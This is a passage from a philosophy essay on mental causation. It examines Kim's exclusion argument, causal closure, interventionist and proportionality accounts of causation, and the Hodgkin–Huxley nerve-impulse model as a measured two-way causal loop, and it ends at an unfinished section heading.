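Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson argue that M and P need not compete, because the causal powers of M are a subset of the powers of P. The student's intention has the power to make her arm go up. Her neural activity has this power too, along with others that a different realizer of the same intention would lack, such as the power to produce a particular trace on an electrode. When a man steps on someone's toe, both he and his foot cause the pain, and the foot's role doesn't make his redundant. In the same way, the intention and the neural activity can both cause the arm to go up, because what the intention contributes is part of what the neural activity contributes.

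On this view, M contributes no power that P lacks, so the view doesn't support those who, like Sperry, wanted the mind to add new forces to the world. A critic can also ask why M should count as a separate property if P already has all its powers. The best answer is probably that the same smaller set of powers recurs with different realizers. Two people who intend to raise an arm share those powers even though their neurons differ, and no description of one exact neural state picks out what they share.

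### Is the physical world closed?

Strong emergentists reject closure, so they can accept distinctness and supervenience and still hold that mental properties have new causal powers. Their view is the boldest reply to Kim and the easiest to test, since it implies that some particles in the brain behave in ways that the physics of particles would not predict.

One traditional argument against non-physical causes uses the conservation of energy. Total energy never changes, so if a non-physical intention pushed an ion, the ion's extra energy would have come from nowhere. Leibniz argued this way from the conservation of momentum and kinetic energy, and Kroedel finds his version unsatisfactory. One difficulty is that the conservation laws apply to a system only if nothing outside acts on it. Applying them to the physical world as a whole assumes that nothing non-physical acts on it, which is the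 argument's conclusion. An emergentist could also propose a new force that conserves energy by storing it and giving it back, as gravity does when a ball rises and falls. Conservation therefore limits what an emergent force could be like, but it doesn't rule one out.

The argument from the success of physics is stronger. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (Ellis, 2020) includes an exchange in which the physicist Carlo Rovelli points out that microphysics has never failed within the range of speeds, energies and sizes where it applies. Many things are too complicated to calculate, but Rovelli thinks this shows only the limits of our tools. Sean Carroll adds that physicists already know the particles and forces that matter at everyday energies. He argues that any unknown particle or force that acted on electrons and nuclei strongly enough to affect a brain would have shown up in experiments,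 and none has.

These experiments mostly involve small numbers of particles, so they can't rule out a law that takes effect only in something as complicated as a brain. But nobody has found such a law. The evidence for closure is inductive, and about as strong as inductive evidence can be.

George Ellis, a cosmologist, denies that microphysics determines what a brain will do, though he agrees that its laws hold everywhere. He argues that because these laws apply to everything, they imply nothing specific without a context. In a brain, the arrangement of connections channels the flow of ions and electrons. Learning alters those connections in response to things like news of a pandemic, which have no description at the level of particles. Bishop likewise holds that the laws of the parts are necessary but not sufficient for what a whole does, and that the context has to provide the missing conditions.

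Rovelli replies by imagining two planets where people play chess. Everything looks the same on both, except that on one of them a player may castle after moving the king. The particles on the two planets could not be in exactly the same state, because players who know different rules have different memories and therefore different synapses, so the micro-state already includes the context. Rovelli accepts that smoking causes cancer, but he takes "smoking" to name a large set of micro-states, many of which evolve into states of another set called "a person with cancer".

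Rovelli's argument about closure is stronger than Ellis's. Ellis is right that a brain's state today doesn't fix what it will do next week, because signals keep arriving from outside. But those signals are physical too, and closure requires only that a sufficient physical cause exist somewhere. Ellis answers that even the state of the whole universe would not be enough, because quantum events are random and chaotic systems such as the weather are unpredictable. Chaos makes prediction impossible in practice, but it doesn't make the laws incomplete. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry explains that closure can accommodate quantum randomness if it is stated for probabilities, so that a sufficient physical cause is one that fixes the chance of the effect. A mental property would have to change that chance to break this form of closure, and Ellis doesn't claim that it does.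 He says that context works by changing constraints, which may be a different kind of cause from a push, and he accepts that once the context is set, microphysics determines the next step.

Chemistry may offer a more direct challenge. Glennan reports that Robin Hendry considers many chemical substances strongly emergent, partly because he thinks the equations of quantum mechanics do not capture important features of molecular structure. Pure liquid water, for example, always contains not only H₂O but also some H₃O⁺ and OH⁻ ions, which help explain its properties. In the same volume, the physicists Stewart Clark and Tom Lancaster discuss metals and other condensed matter, where calculations also need approximations that use large-scale variables. They conclude that these variables only summarize the micro-state and reveal no new influence on it. Hendry's examples show that a molecule studied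 alone is a poor guide to a liquid. They would count against closure only if the particles in the liquid moved differently from how quantum mechanics predicts for all of them together, and the need for approximations is not evidence of that.

### Do causal powers drain away?

Closure does not imply that small physical causes take priority over large ones, but Kim's reasoning about M and P seems to apply to any property that supervenes on another. Ned Block applies it to a series of levels. Mental properties supervene on neural ones, neural on biochemical, biochemical on atomic, and atomic on those of elementary particles. If a sufficient cause at one level excludes causes at the level above, the properties of particles exclude all the others as causes, neural as well as mental.

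The exclusion argument may even imply that nothing causes anything, because physicists do not know whether matter has a bottom level. If every particle has smaller constituents with properties of their own, each level loses its causal powers to the one below. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer using this argument in court. The lawyer says that because we do not know whether there is a bottom level, we do not know whether cancer has ever killed anyone. No court should accept this, since we know that cancer kills people even though the question about physics is unsettled. Block concludes that we should reject the principle that one sufficient cause excludes another.

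Kim anticipated the problem in his 1998 book *Mind in a Physical World*, and Block quotes his two answers. One is that the argument never moves from large things to small ones. The student's intention and her neural activity are both properties of the student, so no causal powers drain from her into her molecules. Kim's 1999 paper illustrates how a whole can have powers of its own with a one-kilogram vase. No part of the vase has that mass, so no single part can produce the vase's effects when it hits the pavement. Block accepts that this answer stops causal powers from draining out of people into their particles, but he thinks it doesn't help. Even if all the properties belong to the student, her mental properties can still lose their causal powers to her neural ones, and those to her biochemical ones.

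Kim also answers that the draining stops at what he calls micro-based properties. A thing has such a property when it consists of certain parts, with certain properties, in a certain arrangement. On this account, being water is the same property as consisting of H₂O molecules suitably arranged, and a property can't lose its powers to itself. Biological properties would keep their powers for the same reason. Only a property that is not identical with any arrangement of parts could lose its powers, and Kim feared that the felt quality of pain might be one.

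This is a good answer for properties that always have the same composition, but many do not. Block's example is rigidity. Diamond is rigid because its atoms form a crystal, while glass is rigid without a crystal structure, so rigidity cannot be identical with either arrangement. Kim's usual response to such cases is to split the property in two, as he did with human and octopus pain. He suggested that a law about pain that holds for humans might fail for Martians, whose brains work differently. But the laws of motion for rigid bodies apply to diamond and glass in the same way as long as both stay rigid. Splitting rigidity would leave out what explains why the two behave alike. Temperature is similar, since it is realized differently in a gas and in a solid.

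Kim therefore cannot preserve the causal role of every ordinary physical property by identifying it with an arrangement of parts. If rigidity and temperature have effects, then a property can be a cause even when different arrangements of parts realize it on different occasions, so multiple realization is no reason to deny that an intention is a cause too.

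## Choosing the cause that makes the difference

Whether the exclusion argument succeeds depends partly on what a cause is. Kim thought of causation as production, in which a cause generates its effect, as when one billiard ball sets another in motion. If the student's neural activity already produces the movement of her arm, her intention seems to have nothing left to produce. The most discussed reply to Kim uses a different view, called difference-making, in which a cause is something whose presence or absence changes whether the effect occurs. On this view, the intention may be a better candidate for the cause than the exact neural activity that realizes it. Her arm would presumably still have gone up if a few of her neurons had fired a millisecond later, but it would have stayed down without the intention.

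### Causes as things an experimenter could change

Woodward's version of this view is called interventionism. It holds that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in a regular way. An intervention is a change to X from outside that affects Y only through X. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, quotes the four conditions that Woodward set for an intervention in 2003. A drug trial can illustrate all four. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each patient gets a drug or a dummy pill.

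- The toss causes the patient to take the drug or not.
- It overrides whatever else would have decided this, such as the patient's own wishes.
- It affects recovery only through the drug, which is why the other patients get a dummy pill.
- It has no correlation with other causes of recovery, such as age.

If more patients recover on the drug, the drug causes recovery. A doctor could not conclude this just by comparing people who chose the drug with people who refused it, because healthier people might have been more willing to take it. Woodward's 2003 definition also requires the experimenter to hold other variables fixed while changing X, except those on the route from X to Y.

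These conditions use the word "cause", so the theory cannot explain causation to someone who lacks the concept. Woodward accepts this and aims only to show how causal claims connect with one another and with experiments.

The definition does not require X to be small. If heating a gas raises the reading on a thermometer, the temperature of the gas is a cause of the reading. In *Downward Causation Defended*, Woodward (2021) adds the condition that a higher-level cause X must have the same effect on Y however the lower level realizes X.

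### Red or crimson?

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It pecks when an experimenter shows it a crimson card. The card's being crimson guarantees that it is red, just as the student's neural activity P guarantees her intention M. Being crimson is also sufficient for the peck, so Kim's reasoning would make the crimson the cause and deny the redness any causal role. But someone told that the bird pecked because the card was crimson might wrongly expect it to ignore a scarlet one. Yablo concluded that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more.

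List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this idea into two conditions. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if both of these are true:

- Presence condition: if F were present, G would be present.
- Absence condition: if F were absent, G would be absent.

Each condition must hold in all the relevant situations most similar to the actual one. Redness meets both conditions. Crimson meets the presence condition but fails the absence condition, because a card that was not crimson might have been scarlet, and the bird would still have pecked at it.

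List and Menzies also give the example of a drug that comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams, where only doses of 150 or more cure the patient. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. What made the difference?

| Candidate cause | Does everyone who takes such a dose recover? | Does everyone else stay ill? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 mg | No, 100 mg is too little | Yes |
| Exactly 150 mg | Yes | No, 200 mg also works |
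| At least 150 mg | Yes | Yes |

The presence condition rules out causes that are too vague, and the absence condition rules out causes that are too specific.

### Monkeys reaching for targets

List and Menzies apply the conditions to a brain using an example from Woodward. Richard Andersen and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology wanted to build prosthetic devices that paralysed people could control by intending to reach for something. They recorded from individual neurons in the parietal reach region of monkeys, which encodes the goal of a reach rather than the details of how the limb will move. Their program matched patterns of firing with reaches to eight targets. It then predicted the monkeys' reaches from the recordings with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

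The signals were average firing rates, in spikes per second. Many different sequences of spikes give the same rate, so many firing patterns can realize the same intention. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, and one exact pattern realizes the intention on this occasion. The intention meets both conditions, because the monkey reaches for the fruit if it has the intention and doesn't if it lacks it. The exact pattern fails the absence condition, because without it the monkey would probably have had a slightly different pattern that realized the same intention, and still reached for the fruit.

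This last step is an assumption. Predicting reaches from firing rates does not show that the timing of single spikes is irrelevant. To show that, an experimenter would have to shift the spikes, keep the rates constant and check that the monkey still reached for the same target. The average rate of a group of cells is also a neural state. The example therefore supports preferring a coarse description of the neurons to a fine one, but does not yet support calling the cause mental rather than neural.

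### When causes at two levels coexist

List and Menzies prove exactly when a higher-level property M and its realizer P can both make a difference to some behaviour B. Three things must be true of the situations most similar to the actual one:

- Whenever M is present, B occurs.
- Whenever M is absent, B does not occur.
- Whenever P is absent but M is still present, B does not occur.

If the last of these holds, List and Menzies call the relation between M and B realization-sensitive, because B would disappear if something else realized M. If the last fails but the other two hold, only M is a cause of B. The lower-level property P can also be the only cause, when B depends on P but M is not specific enough.

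Pigeons can illustrate all three outcomes. In each case below, someone draws a card at random from a box, the card is crimson, and the pigeon pecks.

| The bird pecks at | Cards in the box | Does red make the difference? | Does crimson? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any red | Crimson, scarlet, blue | Yes | No |
| Only crimson | Crimson, scarlet, blue | No | Yes |
| Only crimson | Crimson, blue | Yes | Yes |

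Yablo's bird pecks at any red, and the higher-level cause, red, excludes the lower-level one, crimson. List and Menzies show the reverse with a bird trained to peck only at crimson. Redness fails the presence condition here because the bird would ignore a scarlet card. But if we take the scarlet cards out of its box, every red card it could easily have seen is crimson, so red and crimson both meet the two conditions.

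Kim's principle that a sufficient lower-level property excludes a higher-level cause is therefore false for difference-making. List and Menzies also consider a revised principle, on which a property and its realizer never both make the difference to the same effect. This principle holds only for some systems, so philosophers cannot settle it by analysing the concept of a cause. Where it holds, the higher-level property may be the one that makes the difference. List and Menzies think this is typical of the special sciences, such as psychology, whose researchers usually expect their causal claims to hold whatever realizes the cause.

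The answer also depends on which effect we ask about. Suppose only one exact firing pattern would have moved the monkey's hand along the exact path it took. Then that pattern, rather than the intention, makes the difference to the path. The intention still makes the difference to which target the monkey reaches for. Similarly, the student's intention could cause her arm to go up without causing every detail of the movement.

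### When the remaining detail stops mattering

Woodward does not accept that red excludes crimson. On his definition, a variable is a cause if some change to it would change the effect, and replacing the crimson card with a blue one would stop the pecking. Both descriptions therefore pick out causes. To say what is special about red, he uses a condition called conditional irrelevance. Once the macro-variable has a given value, no change in the micro-detail that is compatible with that value changes the effect. If a and b are micro-states, Φ is the coarse-graining rule and Y(a) is the effect that follows from a, then

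Φ(a) = Φ(b) implies Y(a) = Y(b)

A gas at 20 °C meets this condition for a thermometer's reading. Its molecules constantly exchange energy, but the reading stays the same as long as their average energy does. Whether the gas meets the condition depends on the effect being explained, and the same gas fails it for the path of a smoke particle.

Multiple realization is not enough to make a macro-variable useful, because the realizations may have different effects. In a simplified example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, total cholesterol is the sum of a low-density kind, which promotes heart disease, and a high-density kind, which prevents it. A total of 200 could be 150 of the low-density kind and 50 of the high-density kind, or 100 of each, and the risks would differ. A doctor who knew only that a treatment raised the total could not say whether it would do harm or good. Woodward does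 not require every realization to have the same effect, but almost all of them must.

Experiments could test whether intentions meet the condition. If changing the firing of single neurons without changing an intention also left the action unchanged, that would be evidence that the intention captures everything in the brain that matters to that action.

### Can anyone change an intention and leave the brain alone?

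Baumgartner argues that Woodward's 2003 definition, which was supposed to answer Kim, leads to Kim's conclusion. Suppose we want to know whether the intention M causes a muscle contraction B. M's realizer, P, causes B. Supervenience is not causation, so P is neither a cause nor an effect of M, and its route to B does not go through M. An intervention on M must therefore be independent of P. But M cannot change unless P changes too, so no such intervention is possible and, under the definition, M does not cause B.

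This argument does not rely on Kim's ban on double causation. Baumgartner does not believe the argument's conclusion, and thinks that whether higher-level causes exist is a scientific question. He thinks the argument shows that we must give up either Woodward's definition or the claim that mental properties are distinct from physical ones.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had already replied that a test of M should hold fixed the common causes of M and B, but not M's own realizer. Woodward later revised his definitions similarly. According to Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, the revised version lets an intervention on M change P as well, and no longer requires holding P fixed. Woodward compares this to testing a drug. Researchers can't give patients a drug while holding its chemical composition fixed at that of the placebo, but they wouldn't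 conclude from this that the drug is useless.

Baumgartner replies that such comparisons are circular. Total cholesterol is just the sum of the two kinds, so it cannot compete with them. A non-reductive physicalist, by contrast, says that the intention is distinct from the neural activity. If so, the neural activity might be the only cause while the intention merely accompanies it, and the revised test would give the same result whether or not the intention causes anything.

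He is right that the test cannot detect an extra contribution from the mind. Woodward's revised account works even for a dualist who thinks that laws of nature link a non-physical mind to the brain, since nobody could change that mind without changing the brain too. The test can still show whether changing someone's intention is a way of changing what she does. It doesn't settle whether the intention is identical to the neural activity, and perhaps it shouldn't, because an experiment on a person's behaviour is the wrong way to answer that question.

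### Hemlock and the other cards in the box

If causes must be proportional to their effects, many ordinary causal claims are false. In *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, McDonnell gives the example that Socrates died because he drank hemlock. Another poison would also have killed him, so by the reasoning that ruled out crimson, poison caused his death and hemlock did not. The same reasoning implies that a dog's bark did not wake the baby, because any loud noise would have done so.

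List and Menzies could answer that hemlock fails to qualify as the cause only if Socrates would otherwise have drunk another poison. But when they rule out crimson as the cause, they do not say which other cards the experimenter had, so McDonnell sees no reason to treat the two cases differently.

In McDonnell's other main example, a standard one in the literature on causation, Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock, but if she had not, Billy would have. The breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw, so List and Menzies' conditions imply that her throw did not cause it but "a child's throw" did. Woodward gets the right answer by holding fixed the fact that Billy did not throw. List and Menzies say they are setting aside cases with backup causes, so the example shows that their two conditions are not a complete account of causation, rather than that they fail within their intended range.

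Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, finds a problem even without backup causes. Suppose the pigeon that pecks at any red is shown a crimson card drawn from a box whose only other card is blue. If the card had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the bird would not have pecked. Crimson now meets both conditions and counts as a cause, even though the bird, its training and the card it saw are the same as before and only the undrawn card has changed.

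Jäger also objects that List and Menzies never say how similar a situation must be to the actual one to count. If we consider only the actual situation, the presence condition is true whenever F and G both occur, so it rules out nothing. If we consider too many situations, almost no cause meets the condition, since a person who intends to wave for a taxi may be distracted by a friend and not wave. List and Menzies have a reason to look beyond the actual situation. They cite an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which he writes a letter that gets someone a job. The disappointed rival takes a job in another city, marries there and has descendants. Without the letter those descendants would never have lived or died, but nobody would say that the letter caused their deaths, because so many small changes would have broken the chain of events. The example shows that we expect a cause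 to produce its effect in a range of situations, but not how wide that range should be.

Jäger's remedy is to ask what would have happened if the card had been a different shade of red. The bird would still have pecked, so the card did not need to be crimson. On Jäger's full account, a property and its realizer never both make the difference to the same effect, so the revised exclusion principle is always true, but the higher-level property is often the one that makes the difference. His question resembles Woodward's test for conditional irrelevance, since both keep the card red and vary its shade. This seems the best way to compare levels, because the result depends on how the bird responds to shades of red, not on which cards happen to be nearby.

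### States that functionalists define by their effects

Rellihan (2024) argues in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* that many mental states fail Woodward's own conditions. The argument is about functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role.

Woodward requires that we be able to set a cause and its effect independently of each other. If pain by definition makes an animal avoid the source, nobody can produce pain without avoidance, so pain cannot cause avoidance after all. Rellihan concludes that functionalism contradicts itself. The objection seems weaker if functionalists define pain by what it *typically* does in a species. A patient whose muscles a doctor had paralysed could then be in pain without avoiding anything, because the patient would still be in a state that typically causes avoidance. Rellihan considers a definition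 that uses probabilities and thinks the problem returns, because pain would then be inseparable from a certain probability of avoidance. But a probability for a whole species need not apply to a paralysed patient.

The other part of the argument concerns conditional irrelevance. Suppose that humans, octopuses and cyborgs can all feel pain, each with a different realizer. The differences are irrelevant only if replacing the human realizer with the cyborg's would still produce the same behaviour. Rellihan thinks the replacement would be much more likely to cause a seizure or death. Swapping in a larger part of the system would not help, just as an elephant's whole circulatory system would not work in a mouse.

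This is a serious difficulty for treating "pain" as a single cause across very different species. It is much less serious for one animal, and Rellihan agrees that Andersen's monkeys fit Woodward's condition if only the overall firing rates matter. So conditional irrelevance may support treating an intention as a cause in one monkey, or perhaps in many similar monkeys, without supporting the same claim about a single property that humans share with cyborgs. Rigidity fits the condition better than pain does, since a rigid diamond and a rigid piece of glass can often replace each other without changing how a machine moves.

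### Explaining and producing

Kim could accept much of this and say that it misses the point. He wrote that production is "in many ways a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence", and that mental causation requires production. Rellihan reports that Kim later complained that difference-making is too easy to come by. McDonnell similarly suggests treating proportionality as a mark of good explanations rather than a condition on causes. If that is right, List and Menzies have shown that the monkey's intention explains its reach better than the exact firing pattern does, but they have not ruled out the firing pattern as the cause.

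McDonnell's point is a good reason to reject the claim that higher-level causes exclude lower-level ones. It is a weaker objection to Woodward, who never required causes to be proportional to their effects. He can say that the intention and the firing pattern are both causes, and that the intention leaves out detail that makes no further difference.

Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, shows how this can be true even if the physical account is complete. Suppose a causal model of the student contains only physical variables and fully accounts for her arm's going up. Adding her intention to the model provides no further route to the movement, and someone who already knew all the physical facts would learn nothing new about what she will do. But under interventionism, her intention is a cause if changing it changes the movement in at least one accurate model, and that model can leave out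 the neurons. Weslake concludes that the exclusion principle is false on the best version of interventionism. He adds that the theory has a weakness in cases where the physical cause of an action does not by itself guarantee the mental state.

None of this shows that intentions produce anything. List and Menzies answer that nobody has defined production clearly enough. Kim took the idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who left it undefined. If production means only that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to become pregnant. Other philosophers have tried to define causation by physical processes that run from cause to effect, but these definitions do not easily cover absences. A plant can die because nobody watered it, even though no physical process connects the missing water to its death.

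People who still feel that neurons push and intentions do not would need to explain what pushing is, and then show that it occurs at the level of neurons or particles but not at higher levels. This may be harder than it sounds because, as Weslake notes, it is an open question whether the fundamental theories of physics describe causes at all.

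## A measured two-way loop: membrane voltage and ion channels

By 1952 physiologists had set the voltage across the membrane of a nerve fibre and observed what happened next. Nobody can yet set a person's intention from outside and observe her neurons in the same way. The nerve membrane contains channels, tiny pores that let charged atoms (ions) through. The flow of ions changes the voltage, and the voltage opens and closes the channels. Experimenters have tested each direction separately, so the nerve impulse is probably the clearest case of upward and downward influence in one system.

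### The membrane and its gates

A nerve fibre contains more potassium than the fluid around it and less sodium, and at rest its interior is some tens of millivolts negative. Sodium and potassium cross the membrane through separate channels. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, treated the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre as an electrical circuit that stores charge and lets ions through along parallel paths:

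C dV/dt = I − g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) − g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) − g_L (V − V_L)

Here V is the membrane voltage measured from its resting value, and it is positive when the interior is less negative than at rest. (The 1952 paper uses the opposite sign.) C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current an experimenter supplies. Each g is a maximum conductance, which measures how easily one kind of ion can flow. V_K is the voltage at which potassium has no net flow, about 12 mV below rest, and V_Na is the corresponding voltage for sodium, about 115 mV above rest. The last term is a small leak current.

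The numbers n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe gates in the channels. A potassium channel conducts only when all four of its gates are open, so if n is the proportion of open gates, n⁴ is the proportion of open channels. A sodium channel has three fast gates (m), which open as V rises, and a slower one (h), which closes. For the potassium gates,

dn/dt = a(V)(1 − n) − b(V)n

where a(V) is the rate at which closed gates open and b(V) the rate at which open gates close. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted both rates to their measurements at about 6 °C:

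a(V) = 0.01(10 − V) / (e^((10 − V)/10) − 1)

b(V) = 0.125 e^(−V/80)

If an experimenter holds V constant, n settles where openings balance closings, at a/(a + b). The maximum potassium conductance is 36 millisiemens (mS) per square centimetre, which gives these values:

| | At rest | Held 50 mV above rest |
|---|---|---|
| a(V), per millisecond | 0.058 | 0.407 |
| b(V), per millisecond | 0.125 | 0.067 |
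| Steady value of n | 0.318 | 0.859 |
| n⁴ | 0.010 | 0.544 |
| Potassium conductance, mS/cm² | 0.37 | 19.6 |

So a change of 50 mV raises the steady conductance more than fiftyfold. One real fibre had a lower maximum conductance, but its conductance rose by nearly the same ratio, from about 0.24 at rest to 13.27 at 51 mV.

Hodgkin and Huxley's model was described in terms of channels and gates only later. According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, they never mentioned ion channels in any of their papers. They imagined charged particles that move in the membrane's electric field, and warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture. Craver, in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, stresses that they insisted the model was not an explanation. They did think they had established that voltage-driven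 changes in permeability are enough to explain the impulse, but they left open how the voltage changes the permeability.

### One impulse

In the equations, a 6 mV rise in V from a brief shock dies away, while a 7 mV rise sets off a full impulse. The m gates respond fastest. As they open, sodium flows in and raises V, which opens more m gates. This feedback, called the Hodgkin cycle, takes V to roughly 100 mV above rest within a few milliseconds.

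By then the slower gates are responding. The h gates stop sodium from entering, and the n gates let potassium out, which brings V down again. V drops below its resting value for a while because many n gates are still open. A second shock during this time has little or no effect, since many sodium channels are still blocked and potassium is still carrying charge out of the fibre.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their constants only to measurements at fixed voltages and did not adjust them to match real impulses. Their equations still produced an impulse of about the right height and shape. They also predicted that it would travel along one fibre at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

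### Cutting each arrow in turn

During an ordinary impulse the voltage and the gates change together, so a recording cannot show which affects which. The voltage clamp separates them with an electronic circuit that monitors V and supplies just enough current to hold it at a value the experimenter has chosen. If potassium starts to leave the fibre, the circuit replaces the lost charge at once. The channels can then no longer change V, but they still respond to it. The clamp is an intervention on V in the interventionist's sense because it sets V from outside and overrides its usual causes. It also measures the current through the membrane's channels and leaks, which equals the current the circuit supplies while dV/dt is zero.

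An intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. The clamp fixes the voltage but also drives current through the membrane, so the current might be opening the gates. Hodgkin and Huxley could rule this out. At a fixed voltage, sodium normally flows inwards, but lowering its concentration outside the cell far enough makes it flow outwards. The current rose and fell over the same time course in both cases, so the gates depend on the voltage and not on the current.

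An experimenter can test the upward arrow by changing the channels and letting V vary. Some anaesthetics, for example, block sodium channels, as *How physiology solves the gene‐centric impasse* notes. When enough channels are blocked, a shock that would normally start an impulse no longer does.

### Are voltage and conductance distinct enough?

Woodward argues that when a membrane's voltage affects its channels, a whole is not acting on its own parts, because although a channel is part of a membrane, a conductance is not part of a voltage. He proposes a test, independent fixability, for whether variables are distinct enough to be cause and effect. Variables pass if interventions could set each of them to any of its possible values, whatever the values of the others. A combination of values counts as possible even if it never occurs in nature, as long as logic, mathematics and the meanings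 of the words allow it.

Saying hello and saying hello loudly fail Woodward's test, because nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello. Wanting a beer and drinking one pass, since a person can want a beer and not drink one, or drink one only out of politeness. Philosophers used to argue that a desire could not cause the action it is a desire for, because the two are logically connected, but that argument fails if Woodward's test is right.

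Voltage and conductance pass this test because an experimenter can clamp the membrane at 50 mV and block the potassium channels with a drug, or leave the channels blocked and choose another voltage. Passing the test shows only that voltage is a candidate cause of the conductance. The clamp experiments provide the evidence that it is a cause.

V fails the test when we pair it with the charges on the two sides of the membrane, because nobody can fix all the charges in place and then choose a different voltage. So V does not cause the arrangement of charge that realizes it. The gates complicate this slightly, because they carry charge and so contribute a little to V when they move. Hodgkin and Huxley saw no sign of the current this movement would produce, and thought it could hardly be more than a few per cent of the largest sodium current.

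### Why the loop is not a vicious circle

The gates depend on the voltage and the voltage depends on the gates, but the equations show that this isn't circular. V sets the rates a(V) and b(V), and so how fast n is changing, while the gates help set how fast V is changing. Neither sets the other's current value. That value depends on what happened earlier, and each variable affects the other's value a little later. For example, if V jumps from rest to 50 mV, n takes about 2.1 milliseconds to cover 63% of the distance to its new steady value. Kim's objection to Sperry's vortex, that a pattern cannot bring about the motions it already consists of, therefore does not apply.

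Noble and Bourret (2026), in *The principles of systems biology*, nonetheless call the interaction simultaneous, in contrast to a series of chemical reactions that happen one after another. They are right about the rates, which change at the same instant as V in the equations, but V and n do not determine each other's values at that instant. In their own diagram of the calculation, the output of each time step supplies the starting conditions for the next. Woodward makes the opposite mistake when he says that the model leaves out the delay between a change in voltage and the response of the conductances. The model leaves out any delay in the rates, but the slow response of n is one of its main features.

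Woodward also interprets loops without relying on delays. One arrow runs from V to the channels and another from the channels to V. An intervention on V removes the arrow into V and leaves the arrow out of it, and an intervention on the channels does the reverse. Both arrows are real if each intervention produces the predicted change. He applies this to monkeys, whose rank in a troop and serotonin levels affect each other. A drug that raises a low-ranking monkey's serotonin also raises its rank. To test the other arrow, a researcher could move the monkey to a troop of smaller rivals, where it would rise in rank, and then measure its serotonin.

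### The heart's pacemaker and the claim that no level is privileged

Denis Noble, a physiologist at Oxford, has spent decades applying equations of this kind to the heart. The heartbeat starts in pacemaker cells, which fire without an outside stimulus. Between beats, a slow inward current raises V until it sets off the next impulse. Noble and Bourret show that when V is held constant in a model of such a cell, the channels stop opening and closing rhythmically. No channel in the model oscillates by itself, so the rhythm depends on the whole loop.

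Real pacemaker cells are more complicated. *Pacemaking in the heart* (MacDonald and Quinn, 2026) describes several oscillators that keep one another in step, including the membrane's own and a "calcium clock". *The cardiac pacemakers* (Noble, 2025) describes interlocking networks, any one of which can generate a rhythm. These backups make simple tests of difference-making misleading because they hide how much the actual cause contributes, as with Billy and Suzy's rocks. Noble and Bourret report that one channel protein can supply up to 85% of the current that drives the pacemaker, but that blocking it has an effect of only 10–15% because other currents take over.

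Noble generalizes from such loops to a principle he calls biological relativity. *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* (Noble, Tasaki and colleagues, 2019) states it modestly, saying that before anyone has done the relevant experiments, there is no reason to privilege one level as the source of causes. This is good advice, and the nerve impulse supports it. Noble and Bourret go further, claiming that the principle is mathematically necessary and that a complete bottom-up account of causes in biology is impossible. They argue that differential equations have no definite solution without initial and boundary conditions, and they take the equations to represent upward causation and the conditions to represent downward causation.

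This argument is weak. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, V has its own differential equation, so it is more than a condition imposed on the equations for the gates. A physicist who modelled every ion in the fibre would also need initial and boundary conditions, but these could all be facts about particles. Noble and colleagues accept that some conditions, such as the random motion of molecules, do not come from higher-level organization. In *Biological relativity revisited*, Noble and Ellis later make an exception to the principle, arguing that meaning and values are the preferred origin of causes in conscious organisms making rational choices. The voltage loop does not support that exception, since neither the voltage nor the channels have priority in it.

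### Causes that stay within a level

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, deny that examples like these involve downward causes. They assume that large-scale things have effects, but hold that causes act only within a level, and that apparent causation between levels is a same-level cause combined with a part–whole relation. For instance, when a man starts to play tennis, his muscle cells start to use more glucose. His playing consists partly of nerve signals reaching his muscles. These signals make the muscle cells use ATP, their store of energy, and the ADP left over allows glucose to break down faster. On this account, the tennis does not act on the cells from above, because the events that act on them are part of the tennis.

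We can redescribe the clamp experiment in the same way. The voltage consists of an imbalance of charge across the membrane, and the charges exert an electric force that moves a channel's charged gate. In this description, the causes and effects are all small-scale, and "voltage" is a name for the imbalance as a whole.

Craver and Bechtel add that causation normally runs in one direction, as when a viral infection causes spots but is not caused by them. Parts and wholes, by contrast, change together whichever one an experimenter alters, and they think this is because a change in the whole is a change in some of its parts. Voltage and conductance are not related in this way. After the clamp has raised V to 50 mV, V stays constant while the potassium conductance rises fiftyfold, so a change in conductance cannot simply be a change in voltage. Craver counts one activity as a component of another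 when experimenters can change each by changing the other. Woodward notes that this criterion seems to give the wrong answer here, since two variables in a causal loop also meet it.

The redescription in terms of charges is harder to answer, but part of the disagreement is about the word "level". For Craver and Bechtel, one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does. The membrane's stored charge and its channels are both components in the mechanism of the impulse, so by that definition they are at the same level and the loop between them is ordinary causation. Woodward puts V at a higher level than the channels because V is a property of the membrane and the channels are parts of the membrane.

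The conductance in the equations is also an average over a great many channels, since single channels pass currents of a few picoamperes and open and close at random, according to *Statistical field theory of the transmission of nerve impulses*. Strictly, then, Hodgkin and Huxley measured a loop between two large-scale variables. The step best described as "downward" is the voltage's effect on a single channel's chance of being open. For a potassium channel in the model, that chance rises from about 1% at rest to 54% at 50 mV.

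### What a voltage is made of

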